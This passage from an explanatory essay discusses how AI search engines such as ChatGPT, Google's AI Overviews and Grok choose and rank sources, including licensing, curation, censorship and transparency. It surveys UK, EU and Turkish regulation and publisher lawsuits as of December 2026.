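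Even if an AI search company cites its licensing partners more often, it might not have changed the ranking. A licence can give the search system the full text of paywalled articles, which could allow longer extracts. In the data that Jiang and colleagues collected, ChatGPT was more likely to cite pages with long extracts. Licensing could therefore give partners more links, and other publishers fewer, without the company raising its partners' scores.

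According to PPC Land, the Commission held in its decision that Google does not treat companies equally if it requires them, without justification, to become its business partners to get equal prominence. The Commission also held that Google's sports results are a separate service rather than ordinary search output, because Google fills them mostly with licensed data instead of searching the web. PPC Land argues that this reasoning could apply to anything built mainly on licensed material. An AI answer that drew mostly on paid partners might count as a separate service, although the Commission hasn't applied the reasoning to one.

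### Preferred and blocked sources

Lists of preferred sources can be uncontroversial. Before the American election of 2024, OpenAI had ChatGPT refer people who asked how to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by an association of state election officials. OpenAI announced this and the site favours no party, so "curation" describes it better than "steering". The lists that developers can set for OpenAI's search tool are often less visible, and users of the resulting product may never see them.

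State censorship is harder to study. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", which gives operators there a strong reason to exclude some sources. Censorship could be one reason Baidu's AI search relies much more heavily on a few websites than Google's does, but business interests or a smaller index could also contribute.

An AI answer doesn't show that a page was excluded, so the page's author has little evidence for a complaint. In *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014), New York writers alleged that Baidu had kept their pro-democracy work out of its search results to satisfy the Chinese government. A federal court dismissed the case without deciding whether the allegation was true, because it held that the US Constitution protected Baidu's choice of results either way.

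### The argument for openness

The case for requiring operators to be more open runs as follows:

1. When there are more useful pages than places in the prompt, every top-k cut favours some sources over others.
2. The choice of pages can change the answer.
3. Users can't see which pages the operator left out, or why.
4. Operators should therefore disclose how they choose sources or let outsiders test their systems.

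The first step is simple arithmetic. The experiments on bias support the second, at least for older models. The third is mostly true of current products. xAI is a partial exception because it publishes its instructions to Grok, but these don't reveal the ranking scores or what the model learned in training.

A newspaper doesn't have to publish the stories it rejected, even though readers can't see them and the selection affects what they believe. Those two facts alone therefore don't justify the conclusion. A large answer engine differs in how many people and businesses depend on it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses this reason in *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), which describes Google as a key gateway through which businesses reach consumers. On this argument, a small engine that openly specialises in one political outlook owes the public much less than Google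 or ChatGPT does.

### Would openness help manipulators?

A publisher that knew the exact weight of every ranking signal could write pages to exploit the ranking, and the planted pages described in the previous section show how quickly such pages can affect answers. Google raised this concern with the CMA and asked to withhold the signals behind its ranking scores, along with any information that could help people manipulate its results. The CMA agreed that Google did not have to publish material that could lead to manipulation, or commercial information whose release might significantly harm Google's legitimate interests.

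This is a good reason to keep some things secret, but not everything. A spammer gains nothing from learning that advertisers get no advantage, that the operator's own products have to meet the same criteria as others, or that the model has instructions to distrust newspapers. The case for hiding a list of blocked sites is stronger, since the owner of a blocked site could move it to a new address after learning of the block.

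An independent auditor could test whether money or ownership affects the ranking without publishing the formula. The auditor could swap the publishers' names on identical pages, or mark a publisher as an advertiser, and see whether the ranking changed. The CMA had proposed an independent audit of Google's starting position, which the Guardian Media Group and the travel site Skyscanner, among others, supported. Google called it unnecessary and inefficient and offered to run its own audit. The CMA dropped the independent audit and will instead review Google's plans and regular compliance reports, though it can still commission an outside expert if it has concerns.

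### Is the choice of sources editorial freedom?

The court in *Zhang v. Baidu.com* compared a search engine's choices to those of a newspaper editor. If that comparison is right, a government that told a search company which sources to use would be interfering with the company's speech. This is a serious objection to rules requiring a particular balance of views. Officials who could define balance could also steer the answers, and China's rules show how they might do it.

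The comparison with editors is a weaker objection to disclosure. An editor can choose what to print and still have to label advertisements, and readers generally know which newspaper they are reading and what it stands for. Operators also describe their choices differently from editors. A company that says it ranks pages by relevance and quality is making a claim others can test. A company that wants to offer a conservative or socialist answer engine can say so, and its users can take that into account.

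Even incomplete disclosure is useful. Users found the February 2025 instruction to Grok because xAI had made its prompts public, and xAI removed the instruction after they complained. If the prompt had been secret, they would have seen only a pattern of odd answers. The case for openness is therefore strongest for large operators and for facts that reveal a conflict of interest: payments, ownership, and instructions about particular people or outlets.

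### The law in December 2026

Most of the new rules apply to Google. None of them requires an operator to give equally useful sources equal exposure.

| Measure | Applies to | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK publisher rule | Google | In force since 3 December; controls for single pages due on 3 March 2027 |
| UK fair ranking rule | Google | Takes effect on 17 December |
| EU decision on Google's own services | Google Search | Adopted on 23 July, with 60 days to comply |
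| EU decision on search data | Google Search | Data sharing due to start in January 2027 |
| EU inquiry into publishers' content | Google | Opened in December 2025, with no legal deadline |
| EU Digital Services Act duties | ChatGPT search | Deadline to comply was the end of November |
| Turkish interim order | Google | Issued on 8 October |

#### The UK rules

The publisher rule lets websites refuse to have their content used in Google's AI features without leaving its ordinary search results. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 3 June covers both training and grounding (supplying pages to the model when it answers). Google may not lower a website's ordinary search ranking for refusing, or get around the refusal by obtaining the same content elsewhere. It must also take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately,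 and tell publishers how users engage with their content in AI search.

The rule doesn't require Google to pay anyone. The CMA expects publishers to be in a stronger negotiating position because they have the right to refuse. That probably depends on how easily Google can replace them. If five newspapers report the same event and one withdraws, Google can answer from the other four. A newspaper with an exclusive story has more bargaining power, and so would all five if they withdrew together.

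Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that publishers opting out of Google's AI summaries may lose visibility in the part of the page people see first, while those that stay in may lose visits to the summary. Google introduced the opt-out worldwide on the day the UK ordered it to offer one.

The data Google has to report would not fully explain why a link is missing either. It covers engagement with content that Google's AI features use, so the maker of shoe D might still not learn whether the search missed its page or the top-k cut removed it.

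The fair ranking rule in the *Notice under section 19(1)* of 17 June requires Google to use objective and non-discriminatory criteria for unpaid results, including those inside AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has another commercial arrangement with it, has refused to let AI features use its content, or has exercised legal rights against it. Some publishers asked the CMA to mention AI licensing deals by name, and the CMA replied that the wording already covers them. Google must also explain its ranking publicly and give notice of major changes, 30 business days ahead if publishers can prepare for them and 15 if they can't.

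Several kinds of steering remain outside the rule:

- It excludes paid content, although some companies told the CMA that the line between paid and unpaid results was blurring.
- Google may treat its own products differently for up to six months while it tests a new feature.
- The specific considerations that Google must ignore don't include a publisher's political outlook. The word "objective" might cover it, but the CMA declined to define the term.
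- The rule doesn't apply to ChatGPT, Grok or any other company's engine.

A single publisher also gets limited help. Once at least 50 publishers have complained about a major change within 30 business days, Google has to pass their feedback to the CMA. That process isn't meant for complaints only about one publisher's rank relative to another's, so the maker of shoe D couldn't use it to object that shoe C now ranks higher. Publishers can ask Google to reconsider a penalty that its staff imposed by hand, and can go to an outside dispute process if staff removed them from the index entirely.

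Before the CMA settled the rules, the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), an American research centre, argued that they would fail to promote fair dealing because they did not address the causes of Google's market power. A publisher that objects to how Google treats it still has few other ways to reach the same audience.

#### The European rules and inquiry

The Digital Markets Act forbids Google from ranking its own services above similar ones from other companies, and requires fair and transparent ranking conditions. PPC Land notes that the Commission doesn't have to prove harm, which removes one of the hardest steps in an ordinary competition case. Google can comply by giving rivals equal prominence or by removing the extra prominence it gives its own services.

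The Commission has left open how these principles apply to AI answers. It says that Google has made proposals for AI Overviews and AI Mode and that discussions will continue. The outcome may also depend on whether a written summary legally counts as part of the search engine or as a separate service, because the ban on favouring a separate service may not reach a summary that is merely part of the search engine. PPC Land cites a Frankfurt ruling that interpreted "separate product" narrowly but acknowledged that the status of AI summaries was unresolved.

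A second decision aims to create more alternatives. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google must share anonymised search data with competing search engines, and AI chatbots that offer search can qualify to receive it. The data may help other companies build good rankings, but the decision doesn't regulate whom those rankings favour.

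In a separate competition case, the European Commission is investigating whether Google used publishers' work for AI answers without compensating them appropriately or letting them refuse while keeping their search traffic (*Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*). In July 2026, the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about whether they would use the new opt-out. Five French publisher groups then added evidence about the launch of AI Overviews in France, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. Fines could reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue. The inquiry concerns payment and consent, so even a decision against Google might not change how it chooses among willing publishers.

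Turkey's interim order lets news sites leave Google's AI Overviews while staying in search, and requires Google to offer them non-discriminatory terms that reflect the value of their content, according to *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026).

The main European measure for ChatGPT is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates the risks that large online services pose to society. On August 31, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties for its search function, which are to assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits, provide access to data, and publish transparency reports. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November as the deadline.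 These duties don't specify which sources OpenAI should prefer, but the risks it must assess include effects on elections and public debate, so an auditor could reasonably ask whether its choice of sources tilts political answers.

#### Publisher lawsuits

Publishers have also gone to court, mostly over copying and market power. Dow Jones and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in October 2024, accusing it of copying their articles to produce answers that replace visits to their sites, and of attributing made-up text to them. In September 2025, Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over AI Overviews, alleging that Google uses its power in search to make publishers supply content for the summaries.

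Such cases could lead to damages, licences or a stronger right to refuse. They don't concern which of several useful pages an engine should retrieve, so even if a publisher wins, the engine could still replace it with a competitor in its answers.
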